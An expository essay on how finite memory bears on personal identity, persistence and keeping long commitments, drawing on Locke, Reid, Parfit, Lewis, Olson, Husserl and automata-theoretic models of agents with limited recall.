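# Finite memory, identity through time and long commitments

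## What is being asked: memory, persistence and horizon

Personal identity over time is the philosophical problem of what makes someone who exists now the same individual as someone who existed earlier. Many answers rely on memory, but memory is finite. People forget most of what happens to them, and every machine has a fixed amount of storage. This limit also affects planning and promises, because an agent may have to keep a promise after losing all trace of making it. Philosophers, psychologists, game theorists and computer scientists have each studied part of this, largely separately, and they use "memory", "identity" and "horizon" to mean quite different things.

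For example, an archivist might accept a private diary from a family in 2026 and promise three things for the next thirty years. She will never let anyone copy it (a standing rule). If a second volume turns up, she will write to the family (a triggered rule). On 1 October 2056, she will hand the diary to the national library (a deadline). A law firm or a computer program could make the same promises.

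The standing rule requires her to store very little. She has to keep refusing, in the thirtieth year exactly as in the first. She does not need to know what year it is or how many people have asked, and she breaks no commitment if she is still refusing in year thirty-one. The triggered rule requires a bit more. She has to remember the link between event and response through decades in which nothing happens. Once the second volume appears, she has to remember that it has appeared until she posts the letter, and then remember that she sent it, or she will write again. The deadline differs from both because no event in the archive marks it, so she has to keep track of how much time has passed or consult something that does, such as a calendar. Automata theory gives exact figures for these differences.

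None of the three requires her to remember the afternoon when she promised. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who refuses copies, with no idea that she ever gave her word, is keeping a promise or only behaving as if she were.

### Persisting, feeling continuous, keeping one's word

Suppose that in 2056 a woman hands over the diary. Is she the archivist of 2026? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* treats this as a question of whether the earlier and later beings are numerically one thing or two. Persistence, in this sense, is being numerically the same agent at two times, whatever the agent believes or feels about it. In everyday speech, "the same person" can mean something else. A colleague who says the archivist "isn't the same person since her illness" means that she has changed, and takes for granted that she still exists. *Personal Identity* also distinguishes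 persistence from the evidence for it. A court may rightly identify you by your fingerprints, but they are not what makes you the person who was there, since you could survive losing your fingers.

Philosophers disagree about whether memory helps make someone the same person over time or is only evidence that they are. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, point out that the view usually attributed to Locke counts memories of past experiences among the things that make me the same person. His eighteenth-century critics Thomas Reid and Joseph Butler rejected that view but still treated memory as the best evidence of having existed in the past. Both sides drew on the familiar sense that it was I who did that.

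The sense of continuity is an agent's feeling or belief that it is the one that existed earlier and will exist later. Psychologists measure it mostly by asking people about it. Davis, Tippett and Addis (2026), in *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*, list instruments including interviews, rating scales and a Venn diagram of present and past selves, and concede that each captures only one aspect. Their review starts from the puzzling finding, in some studies, that people with serious loss of memory for events report feeling fundamentally the same person as often as healthy controls do. Other studies find some disruption. Both sets of findings concern the sense of continuity, not whether someone is in fact the same person. A man who sincerely believes he is Napoleon has a sense of continuity with someone who died in 1821, but he is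 not Napoleon. Few people conclude that a patient under general anaesthetic has stopped existing, even though she has no sense of continuity at the time.

Whether commitments persist is a separate question. A commitment is an undertaking made at one time that is meant to settle what the agent does later. The archivist might die in 2040 and leave a contract in the file, so that her successor delivers the diary on the right day and the undertaking outlives her. Or she might live to 2056 in perfect health, remember the promise clearly, and still sell the diary to a collector, in which case the promise did not settle what she did.

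### How far ahead

In artificial intelligence, "horizon" usually means how far ahead an agent considers consequences when it decides what to do. *Planning Horizon*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a dog, which will turn and run towards its owner for a reward a moment later but plausibly does nothing for the sake of a reward some months off. The textbook distinguishes agents that do not plan, agents that look ahead a fixed number of steps, agents that look ahead to an end point without knowing how many steps away it is, and agents that plan to go on forever. Its example of the last kind is the module that keeps a legged robot upright.

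That robot may go to the scrapyard next week. Its foresight horizon is infinite by design, but its persistence horizon, the time for which it will actually exist, is a few days. A commitment horizon, which differs from both, is how long an undertaking governs action. The archivist's ban on copying has a commitment horizon of thirty years but needs hardly any foresight, because she only has to say no each time someone asks. Her colleague in conservation may use thirty years of foresight to work out in detail what damp will do to the paper by 2056, but forget by Friday that he promised to order a dehumidifier.

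A limit on memory is first a limit on how far back an agent can look. It may shorten one of these horizons without affecting the others, so "an agent with a short memory has a short horizon" is several claims, each needing its own argument.

### Kinds of memory

Psychologists commonly divide long-term memory into procedural and declarative. Procedural memory is skill, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Declarative memory holds facts and beliefs, and Klein and Nichols follow the psychologist Endel Tulving in dividing it into semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory stores facts without a record of when or where one learned them. Some of these facts are about oneself. For example, most people know where they were born without remembering the birth. Episodic memory is the recall of particular events as one's own past experiences.

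So the archivist may retain her promise in several ways. She may relive the afternoon she made it at the family's kitchen table. She may just know that she promised, the way she knows her blood group. Or she may have neither kind of memory, only a habit of steering readers away from the photocopier.

How much to pack into "episodic" is itself in dispute. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, requires three components: a self, a sense of subjective time, and what he calls autonoetic awareness, the special consciousness that goes with re-experiencing one's own past. He had not always asked for so much. As De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, tells the history, Tulving's distinction of 1972 concerned kinds of information and ways of processing it, and the requirement of a special consciousness arrived only in 1985. De Brigard thinks the addition was a mistake and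 wants the older, functional definition back. For a machine a good deal hangs on this. A log of dated and located events comes fairly close to the 1972 notion and has no obvious claim to meet the later one. (Tulving's own table of 1983, which De Brigard reprints, has a row for applications to artificial intelligence: "questionable" for episodic memory, "excellent" for semantic.)

Psychologists call remembering to do something prospective memory. *Development and validation of a novel Context-Based Prospective Memory Task* describes its two parts as remembering what the task was and remembering at the right moment that there is something to do. Researchers also separate event-based tasks, cued by an event, from time-based tasks, cued by a time. The archivist's triggered rule is event-based and her deadline is time-based. Her standing rule fits less well. One could describe it as event-based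 ("when someone asks, refuse"), but a prohibition that has become second nature looks more like procedural memory.

Laera, Del Missier and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for cues over time*, compared the two types in an experiment with 94 young adults. The participants judged whether strings of letters were French words. In one block they also had to press a key whenever the syllable "OUR" or "ANT" appeared. In another they had to press it every two minutes, and they could call up a clock for three seconds at a time. The average number of clock checks rose from fewer than one in the first half-minute of the interval to more than three in the last. Accuracy on the timed task was 99% and 96% in the study's two groups, against 85% and 81% for the syllables. The timed task had no outside prompt, but the clock kept the time, and participants only had to remember to look at it. The clock was an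 external record, meaning information kept outside the agent that the agent can consult later. Two minutes at a screen are very different from thirty years in an archive, though, and a calendar is only useful to someone who still knows to open it.

### Internal state and recall window

All these kinds of memory are part of an agent's internal state, which is everything it carries from one moment to the next that can affect what it does. A person's internal state includes moods, habits and bodily condition as well as anything she could report. *Agent architectures and hierarchical control* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023), a set of lecture slides that goes with the same textbook, explains that a machine agent has access only to what it has remembered of its history. At each step it therefore has to compute both what to do and what to remember from its present memory and what it is perceiving.

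A thermostat with a latch is about the smallest interesting case. The latch starts open. If the temperature ever passes 60 °C, an alarm sounds and the latch closes permanently. Years later, an engineer presses a test button, and a lamp lights if the latch is closed. In a loose sense, the thermostat remembers that the alarm went off. But it has no record of when that was, how hot the room became, or how many times it happened, because all those histories leave it in the same internal state.

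Now replace the latch with a recall window, which is memory limited to the last *m* events, with everything older lost. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, define this for players of a repeated game. A player has *R*-recall if, once *R* periods have gone by, its choice at time *t* depends only on what everyone played in the last *R* periods,

*a*(*t* − *R*), …, *a*(*t* − 1).

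As each new event enters the window, the oldest drops out. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the same condition to AI agents, on the grounds that many practical policies depend only on a recent stretch of interaction.

Suppose the alarm sounded *m* + 1 readings ago and every reading since has been normal. The window then holds *m* normal readings, just as it would if the alarm had never sounded, so the lamp has to behave the same way in both cases when the engineer presses the button. A larger *m* only postpones this failure, while the latch needs just two positions to record indefinitely that the alarm sounded. However, the window preserves the order and details of recent events, which the latch discards.

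The game-theoretic definition leaves a loophole because the window includes the player's own past moves. An agent can therefore carry information forward in its own conduct, provided that the conduct never lapses. If the lamp stayed on continuously after an alarm, a window of a single period would be enough, because the agent could see that the lamp had just been on and keep it on.

A recall window is only one way to use internal states. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) states formally that every rule with finite recall can run on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, a rule for acting in each state and a rule for moving between them. But an automaton doesn't have to use its states to record the latest periods, so it can retain information from arbitrarily long ago.

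Shopping gives a less artificial comparison. In Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents a household agent buys rolls in bulk when the price drops below 90% of the average over the last twenty days. The obvious way to follow that rule is to keep a window of twenty prices. The agent in Poole and Mackworth's slides, which buys chips, makes do with one number and revises it at each step:

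average := average + (price − average) × 0.05

The weight of any past price in that number shrinks by 5% a step, so it halves about every fourteen steps and, ignoring rounding, never reaches zero. The agent could not reproduce any old price, but all of them still slightly influence what it buys.

### Four positions

One view of personal identity holds that a later person is you if she can remember your experiences, or if a chain of overlapping memories, beliefs and intentions connects her to you. Philosophers traditionally credit the memory version to John Locke. Modern defenders of broader psychological versions include Derek Parfit, Sydney Shoemaker and David Lewis.

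Others hold that an agent can persist without recalling anything. Eric Olson, Peter van Inwagen and Paul Snowdon tie persistence to the body or the living organism. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) describes minimalists who tie it to bare sentience.

A third group holds that agents make their own unity over time, by forming plans and sticking to them or by living their lives as a story. Marya Schechtman is a leading defender of the narrative version, which her earlier entry *Personal identity* (2011) summarizes as defining the unity of a person's life as a narrative unity. Christine Korsgaard and Michael Bratman emphasize agency and planning.

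Game theorists and computer scientists describe an agent as a finite set of internal states, with rules for acting and for moving between states. Abraham Neyman and Ehud Kalai did early work on such models in the 1980s. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives the practical reason for using them, which is that artificial agents always have finite memory.

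The automaton view is not quite a rival to the others, because it concerns what such an agent can do and leaves open what makes it numerically the same agent. Observation cannot settle every disagreement among the remaining views. A memory theorist and an organism theorist could agree on every fact about an amnesic patient and still disagree about whether she is the individual who fell ill. But observation can show which parts of an agent's past its sense of continuity and its commitments depend on.

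Suppose the archivist loses all her episodic memories in 2040 but keeps refusing copies. On the memory view, her tie to 2026 has weakened, unless other kinds of links make up for the loss. On the organism view, her persistence is unaffected. Those who look to plans and stories would ask whether she still treats the diary as her own undertaking, while an automaton theorist would check only whether the state that produces the refusals is intact. Amnesia and dementia provide real cases like this.

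Or suppose that she sees the loss coming and leaves herself instructions. If she later follows them as she would have followed her own recollection, then her commitment did not depend on recall. Reading them as orders from a stranger would be some evidence for the memory and narrative views. The family can judge her only by what happens to the diary, so their side of the bargain tests how much trust depends on her internal state. With a language-model agent, a program that acts through a model trained on text, engineers can open the memory store, delete one record at a time while leaving the rest untouched, and see which of the three promises fails.

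## Identity as a chain of memories

On the simplest memory view, the woman who hands over the diary in 2056 is the same person as the archivist of 2026 if she can remember being that archivist. John Locke gave this view its classic form in 1694, in a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (book II, chapter 27).

For Locke, a lump of matter stays the same lump only as long as it keeps the same atoms. An oak constantly exchanges atoms, and a forester may cut half of it off, but it remains the same oak as long as one life continues through the changes. So whether something has persisted depends on what kind of thing it is. Michael Ayers, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke, John (1632–1704)* (1998), quotes Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing at different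 times and places". Locke reasons that if this is what a person is, consciousness should make someone the same person over time, just as a continuing life makes an oak the same oak. Someone whose consciousness reaches back to a past act is therefore the person who did it.

Locke supports this with two imaginary cases. Suppose that a prince's soul moves into a cobbler's body and takes the prince's consciousness of his past with it. Locke thinks everyone can see that the person now in the cobbler's body is the same person as the prince, though nobody would call him the same man. Now suppose that someone alive today has Socrates' soul but remembers none of Socrates' actions as his own. Locke denies that he is the same person as Socrates. If both judgments are right, neither the body nor the soul makes someone the same person.

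The prince in the cobbler's body is also accountable only for what the prince did, and accountability is the point of the theory for Locke. He calls "person" a "forensic term", meaning one used to assign praise, blame and punishment. Ayers explains that Locke wanted to show that immortality is compatible with materialism. People can believe in the Last Judgment without settling whether souls are immaterial, provided that memory makes the resurrected person's consciousness continuous with that of the person who died. Locke thought it reasonable to expect that on that day nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of. On his account, human courts punish a drunk for acts he can't recall only because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretence.

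A course handout by deRosset (2025) states two principles that make identity matter in practice. The first is that it is legitimate to punish someone for a crime only if he is the person who committed it. The second is that if some future person is you, it is irrational not to care about that person's happiness. Locke's theory fits the principle about punishment well, at least for people who remember their crimes, but it fits promises badly. If the archivist has lost every memory of the afternoon when she promised, then by Locke's test she is not the person who promised, and nobody alive owes the family anything.

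### Reid's officer

Thomas Reid published the most famous objection in 1785. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be a brave officer, captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, and late in life becomes a general. When he takes the standard, the officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers taking the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. Reid then argues as follows.

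1. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive: if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, the general is the boy.
4. The general does not remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

The general therefore both is and is not the boy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* traces this contradiction to treating memory as sufficient for identity, to conclude that the officer is the boy, and also as necessary for it, to conclude that the general is not. Memory can't be both, because it is not transitive. You can remember a time when you remembered something that you have since forgotten.

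Any agent with a recall window of *m* events ends up in the general's position after slightly more than 2*m* events. At event *m* it still remembers event 0, but at event 2*m* it remembers event *m* and not event 0. If Reid is right, no agent that steadily forgets can satisfy Locke's theory for long.

The usual repair still treats memory as sufficient for identity but no longer requires direct memory. The general is the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. H. P. Grice proposed a theory of overlapping memories in 1941, Anthony Quinton broadened the links in 1962 to include character, and John Perry and Derek Parfit developed further versions. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, compares this kind of chain to a long train, whose front and rear cars do not touch but belong to one train because each car is coupled to the next.

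Parfit's *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) gives the definitions that most of the later debate uses. A direct psychological relation holds between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness is the holding of these direct relations, and it comes in degrees because they can vary in number and strength. Continuity (called chain continuity here) is the holding of an overlapping chain of direct relations. Each link must contain enough of them, and once that threshold is fixed, continuity either holds or doesn't. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit sets the threshold at half the number of direct connections that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.

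If the forgetful archivist still intends to deliver the diary, that intention links her directly to her 2026 self, even though she no longer remembers the afternoon. If she has lost the intention too, a chain of memories may still link her to that self indirectly.

A chain of memories that runs only backwards from the present can miss part of a person's life. Suppose a man drinks too much at a wedding and remembers nothing after the speeches. None of his later memories lead back to his dancing at midnight, so the chain leaves it out. But he still remembered the speeches while he was dancing, and he remembers them the next day, so a chain that may run back to the speeches and then forward to midnight includes the dancing. Allowing both directions creates a problem in the case philosophers call division, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies and each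 of the resulting people remembers the earlier life. A chain could then run back from one of them to the earlier life and forward to the other, so that two people in different rooms would count as one. Parfit's original theory therefore treated continuity as sufficient for identity only when it does not branch.

### Butler's charge and quasi-memory

Half a century before Reid's book, Joseph Butler raised a different objection. Knowing something presupposes that it is true, so the knowledge cannot make it true. Butler argued that, in the same way, being conscious of having done something presupposes that you did it, so the consciousness cannot make you the person who did it.

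The objection is hard to evade because seeming to remember is not enough. A man who wrongly believes he is Napoleon may seem to remember losing at Waterloo. The memory theorist therefore has to count only genuine memories, and the obvious difference between this man's memory and Napoleon's is that Napoleon was the one who lost. But then the definition of "same person" contains the idea it was meant to explain. Chains of memory don't solve this, since every link must also be a genuine memory.

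Sydney Shoemaker's reply, in 1970, was to define a kind of memory that leaves open whose experience it was. In Parfit's version, which Klein and Nichols discuss, I have an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if

- I seem to remember having the experience,
- someone did have it, and
- my apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

The madman fails the causal condition, so the definition excludes him without mentioning who he is. An ordinary memory is a quasi-memory of one's own experience. Parfit gives the example of Jane, who agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She wakes up seeming to remember a visit to Venice that only Paul made, which is a quasi-memory but not a memory. A theorist can now build the chain from quasi-memories and the other direct relations, and use it to define personal identity.

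A lot depends on what counts as "the right kind of way". If I read about a party in my old diary and then start to picture it, the party caused the picture, but only through what I wrote. Parfit's first account required the normal cause, which is the continued existence of the brain. In the 1976 paper he also sees grounds for allowing any reliable cause. Either condition can be stated without referring to the same person, which is all the reply to Butler needs.

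John McDowell doubted, in *Reductionism and the First Person* (1997), that anyone could build an account of persons from quasi-memory. When someone remembers being in Venice, part of what she remembers is that she was there. She doesn't have to work out from an image of Venice whose visit it was. So Jane would at first take the visit to be her own, and would have to correct this as one corrects for an optical illusion. She can do this only because she already knows what it is to remember her own past. On this view quasi-memory is ordinary memory with something taken away, so ordinary memory can't be built from it. Marya Schechtman had argued similarly in 1990 that any supposed quasi-memory will either be a delusion or take personal identity for granted.

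Klein and Nichols answer Schechtman with a real patient. R.B., an engineer, suffered a head injury in 2002 when a car hit his bicycle. For some months he could call up scenes from his past at will, such as a childhood day on a beach in New London, but they did not feel like his. He compared the beach to a photograph of someone else's holiday. He was not deluded, since other people confirmed that the scenes had happened. Klein and Nichols conclude that a person can have the content of a memory without the sense that it is their own.

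That is a good answer to the claim that they are inseparable, but a weaker one to McDowell. R.B. had forty years of ordinary memories and never doubted, when he thought about it, that the scenes came from his own life. His case therefore does not show that anyone could have quasi-memories first and acquire the idea of a personal past afterwards.

A memory theorist may not need a non-circular account, however. Lewis thinks it is necessarily true, and informative, that trains are cars joined by couplings, but he denies that this reduces trains to anything more basic. Someone could learn from it what keeps a train in one piece, even if nobody could explain a coupling without mentioning trains. Green (1999) considers a similar defence of Locke in *Circularity objection*, a set of course notes. Locke may only have wanted to show that the identity of persons does not depend on the identity of any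 substance, and a circular account might still show that. Green says the circularity bothers him even so. It does weaken the theory as an analysis of what "same person" means, but it matters much less to the question of what happens to the links in a person's chain of memories when memory runs out.

### Links that fade over fifty years

Suppose that someone lives for 1,000 years and that all her direct links fade at a steady rate, reaching zero after fifty. The strength of the link between two days that are *d* years apart is then

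*L*(*d*) = 1 − *d*/50 for *d* up to 50, and 0 beyond that.

The link between neighbouring days is about 99.995% of full strength. It falls to 50% for days 25 years apart and to zero for days 50 years apart. If a promise falls due in 30 years, like the archivist's, the link between the day it is made and the day it falls due is 40% of full strength.

With the threshold at one half, a single link can span at most 25 years, so forty links can connect the two ends of her life. A day-by-day chain would need some 365,000 links, each almost at full strength. Either way, chain continuity covers the whole millennium, and on the repaired memory view she is one person throughout. But two days picked at random from her life have a slightly less than 10% chance of any direct link, compared with about 86% in an eighty-year life with the same rate of fading. Her unity therefore depends more on the chain,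 and less on direct links, the longer she lives.

Finite memory does not by itself imply that memories fade steadily to zero, which is a separate assumption. Suppose only that she has room for memories of 18,000 days, about fifty years' worth. When she dies after 365,250 days, she can directly remember at most one day in twenty, however she forgets. Her rule for forgetting determines which days she remembers and how far back they go. If she always discards the oldest, she has a recall window of fifty years. If she thins her memories out evenly, she keeps a few from every year of her life. She could also reserve one place for the afternoon of an important promise and still remember it 900 years later.

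A chain of memories can continue even if a person can hold only a little at a time. Someone who has room for only two days of memories, and loses the older day each morning, still has memories that overlap all the way back, though Parfit's threshold might require more connections from one day to the next than she has. The chain breaks when too much is lost at once, as it would if a person who remembered fifty years lost everything overnight, including her character and intentions.

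### How many people was Methuselah?

David Lewis discusses a life like this in *Survival and Identity* (1976), using the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969. Lewis imagines that new memories crowd out the old ones. At 150, Methuselah has hardly any memories from before he was twenty, and when he dies he has hardly any from before his 839th year. His opinions, character and ambitions change at a similar pace.

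Lewis agrees with Parfit that mental continuity and connectedness are what matters in survival. He wants these to coincide with being the same person, so he does not conclude that the chain makes Methuselah one person. He treats a person as a sum of stages, each of which thinks, walks and talks as a person does, but only briefly. Uzquiano states the definition in lecture notes also titled *Survival and Identity*. For a collection of stages to be a person, every stage in it must bear the relation that matters to every other, and the collection must not be part of a larger one of which the same is true. The course handout *Lewis* (2001) explains the second condition with the example of someone's Tuesday stages, which all bear the relation to one another but which nobody wants to count as an extra person.

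Connectedness has degrees, so Lewis has to choose a cutoff, and he supposes it is 137 years. Stages further apart than that do not belong to the same person. Every stretch of exactly 137 years in Methuselah's life is therefore the life of one person, but his whole life is not. If we divide his life into days, one stretch begins on each of the first 304,000 or so, which makes that many overlapping people. Lewis asks how many of them are in the room when Methuselah spends his 300th birthday alone. If each stage lasts a day, there are about 50,000, and if time is infinitely divisible, there are infinitely many.

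Lewis has a way of counting that softens this apparent refutation. Two roads that merge for a mile count as one for a pedestrian crossing there. In the same way, as Uzquiano explains, we can count people who share their present stage as one for as long as they share it, so by this count there is one person in the room.

Noonan's *Personal Identity* (2003) shows that the crowd doesn't depend on the choice of 137 years, because it follows from two much weaker claims: in any two successive years, some single person is present in both, and no single person is present in both the first year and the 900th. The person present in the first year must therefore stop existing before the 900th. In his final year, someone else must be present who lives on into the next. So at least two people are in the same place at the same time, thinking the same thoughts.

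Promises make the position look stranger still. Suppose that on his 300th birthday Methuselah promises to do something on his 400th. Only about 27% of the people who make that promise will exist when it falls due, those who began after his 263rd birthday. If he promises something for his 450th birthday, none of them will exist by then. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) rejects Lewis's view as "highly implausible", arguing that counting by stages does not rescue it and leads to further absurdities.

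Parfit thinks Lewis misread the everyday remark "He will be a different person". Like the colleague's remark about the archivist's illness, it reports only that someone has changed. Methuselah would become someone else only if continuity were broken, and fading connectedness does not break it. This seems the better description, since it lets the memory theorist say that the man who made the promise still exists to keep it, however weakly he is connected to his earlier self. But it means that identity and what matters can no longer coincide, because identity is all or nothing and connectedness has degrees.

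### Caring less about a distant self

Parfit accepts that result and draws a conclusion about prudence. Many people care less about their distant future just because it is distant. Others care less because they expect fewer of their present hopes, plans, loves and ideals to survive into it. Parfit argues that if connectedness is part of what matters, the second group can defend their attitude, because where what matters holds to a lesser degree, "it cannot be irrational to care less". This contradicts the principle that it is always irrational not to care about someone who will be you.

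Parfit accepts that having weak links to yourself in old age doesn't make saving for it any less in your interest, because the notion of self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a life. But he questions whether self-interest, so understood, should have such a central place in accounts of rational action. He also notes that even if these links are weak, you have no such links to other people. In *Reasons and Persons* he goes further and treats connectedness as more important than continuity, both in theory and in practice.

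If the woman with the thousand-year life cares about each future day in proportion to its link with today, nothing more than fifty years ahead matters to her. Her foresight horizon is then fifty years, though her persistence horizon may be 900. Her whole future matters as much to her as 25 years would at full weight, and another 9,000 years of life would add nothing.

John Rawls had objected in 1971 to this sort of discounting. He wrote that someone who prefers the near future merely because it is near is not viewing all moments as equally parts of one life. Parfit agrees that they are equally parts of one life, but replies that this is irrelevant if identity is not what matters. He adds that Rawls may have meant to criticize only discounting for time itself. The disagreement is then about whether belonging to the same life is in itself a reason for concern, and Parfit's paper assumes without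 argument that it is not.

Intuitions about long lives do not settle the question either. Big Questions Online reports that the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines himself at 969 under the name Jo-Jo, with different interests and values and no memory of being Kagan. He says that Jo-Jo would be him, "but so what?" The article replies that ordinary lives contain the same gap. Its author, at 64, remembers nothing from when he was four, and presumes that the four-year-old had no reason to care about him. Parents may disagree. A mother who keeps her son out of the midday sun is acting partly for the sake of the man he will be in his sixties, and she would still do it if she learned that he will forget his childhood. But her concern for that man does not prove that the boy would be irrational to lack it.

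Parfit thinks that neglecting one's later self can be morally wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* he describes a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If the boy's links with his older self are weak enough, Parfit thinks we should criticize him roughly as we would for harming someone else. Most people would call the boy irrational, but Parfit would then call the fault moral. In the 1976 paper he worries that later selves would otherwise be "disenfranchised".

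Another problem affects planning. Suppose the woman can arrange either one month's holiday forty years from now or three months' holiday forty-eight years from now. The links are 0.2 and 0.04, so the single month counts for 0.2 and the three months for 0.12, and she books the single month. Thirty years later the links have risen to 0.8 and 0.64, so the single month counts for 0.8 and the three months for 1.92. She now wishes she had chosen the three months, though she has learned nothing new. If her concern follows her links, she can predict when she books that she will later want to undo her plan.

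She would avoid this if she cared about tomorrow's self and therefore about whatever that self will care about. Her concern would then pass from each day's self to the next, shrinking by about one part in 18,000 each day. After fifty years 37% of it would remain instead of nothing, and after a century 14%, but after 1,000 years only about two parts in a billion. Because her concern shrinks by the same proportion every year, she would choose the three months' holiday at the start and still prefer it thirty years later. Parfit's argument permits either way of caring, because it shows at most that it is not irrational to care less about a weakly linked future.

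## Persistence without a stored past

Memory theorists hold that an agent persists only where something links each stretch of its life to the next, and the agent has to store most of those links. Many philosophers argue instead that an agent has to persist before it can have a past to remember, and that it could still persist after its memories were gone.

### Memory as testimony

Thomas Reid, who devised the case of the forgetful general, also had a theory of his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected the whole picture of memory as a storehouse. Locke had admitted that ideas exist only while someone perceives them, so nobody can literally store one, and he wrote that the mind paints them anew instead. Reid asked what the mind copies from. To repaint an earlier idea it would already have to remember that idea. He also asked how a picture in the mind now could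 tell anyone about last year: "What mark does it bear of the date of its archetype?" (He complained, too, that nobody had observed the impressions that experience supposedly leaves on the brain. That complaint has dated. Neuroscientists can now make a mouse freeze in fear by reactivating the cells that were active when it learned to fear a place.)

Reid thought that we remember the event itself, not a stored picture of it. A memory consists of a conception of the event and a belief that it happened to us, which we don't infer from anything. A woman who remembers her graduation does not examine an image and work out that she must have been present. She could not remember the graduation unless she had been there, so remembering it means that she existed at the time. But she was also at her third birthday party and remembers nothing of it, so forgetting an event doesn't show whether she existed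 at the time.

Klein (2012), in *The sense of diachronic personal identity*, quotes Reid's view that thoughts, actions and feelings change every moment, but the self that has them is permanent. Reid's evidence is that he remembers not only a conversation of twenty years ago, but also "that it was done by me who now remember it". Hume had started from the same constant change and concluded that nobody is strictly the same person over time, whereas Reid and Joseph Butler concluded that something in us does not change. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, reports Butler's view that nothing can gain or lose a part and strictly remain the same thing. By that standard, Locke's oak is a different oak after one autumn, except in a loose sense that is enough for practical purposes. Butler and Reid thought that persons are the same in the strict sense, which means that a person has no parts to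 lose. Reid pointed out that a man who loses an arm is no less the same person. He thought personal identity was simple and could not be explained by more basic facts.

This theory suits promises much better than Locke's does. The archivist who has forgotten the afternoon at the kitchen table is still the woman who gave her word, and she still owes the family their diary. But the theory has trouble with doubtful cases. Suppose someone suggests that another simple self replaced Reid's at midnight and took on its memories. Reid could cite only his memories as evidence against this, but he would have the same memories if it were true.

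### The animal in the chair

Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) defends animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism and persists as organisms do. Locke accepted something like this account of persistence for "the same man" but not for "the same person". Olson denies that the man and the person are two different things.

His main argument starts with the human animal sitting in your chair. It has a healthy brain, so presumably it is thinking. You are also sitting there and thinking, so unless the chair holds two thinkers, you are the animal. Someone who disagrees has to explain either why an animal with a working human brain cannot think or how you could know which of the two thinkers you are.

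Olson's opponents have tried both replies. Sydney Shoemaker denied that the animal, strictly speaking, thinks. Lynne Rudder Baker held that the animal constitutes you, roughly as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue, so that you share its thoughts without being identical to it. David Lewis's way of counting merged roads would also work, since a person and an animal that share their present stage would count as one for now. Each reply has drawbacks, and Olson's conclusion is at least the simplest.

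An organism stays alive by breathing, circulating blood and turning food into its own tissue, and the brainstem regulates much of this. None of these processes requires memory. If you are an organism, you were once a foetus with no mental life, and you would still exist if you fell into a permanent vegetative state. The archivist could lose every memory, skill and intention overnight, and the same animal would be in her bed in the morning.

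Mental links are not enough for persistence either. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, the part of the brain most involved in thought and memory, into another woman's empty skull. She wakes up remembering your life and believing she is you. Olson has to say that she is wrong, and that you are the mindless body on the other table. Most people find this very hard to accept, for the same reason that they side with the prince in the cobbler's body. Olson responds that our practical concerns may not follow identity. It might be reasonable to hold the waking woman to your promises, though she never made them. This answer is defensible, but it leaves animalism with almost no implications for commitments.

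### Hearing a tune

Dan Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher belong to phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies experience as the subject lives through it. They begin with the minimal self, the first-person way of having experiences, which requires no name, character or life story. When you have a toothache, for example, you feel the pain as yours before you reflect on it. According to Gärtner's *The Functional and Embodied Nature of Pre-reflective Self-consciousness*, many philosophers hold that every conscious experience includes this kind of self-awareness. Baggio and Gallagher (2026), in *Minimal self-sentience*, connect it with what William James called the "warmth and intimacy" of one's own bodily feeling, and they trace it to the constant feedback between an organism's movements and its surroundings.

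A toothache lasts, however, and so does the one who has it. To explain this, phenomenologists turn to Edmund Husserl's 1905 lectures on time. His standard example is hearing a melody. The opening of "Frère Jacques", for instance, goes C, D, E, C.

1. The first C sounds, and you hear it as happening now. Husserl calls this the primal impression. You also have an inarticulate sense that more is coming, which he calls protention.
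2. D sounds. The C has stopped, but you are still aware of it as just past. This is retention.
3. E sounds. You retain the previous moment whole, and that moment already included the C as just past. So you now have D as just past and C as a little further back.
4. C sounds again, and you hear it as a return to the opening note.

If brackets enclose whatever a moment retains, your awareness runs C, D(C), E(D(C)), C(E(D(C))). *Big chunks of blank memory* explains that with impressions alone you would have a series of changing contents and no tune. If the earlier notes stayed with you as present, you would hear a chord. To hear a tune, you need to retain the notes as past and in order. A note's place in the nesting marks how long ago it sounded, which is one answer to Reid's question about dates. You also need protention, which is why you wince straight away if the pianist plays an F sharp where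 the second C should be, without having predicted anything in words.

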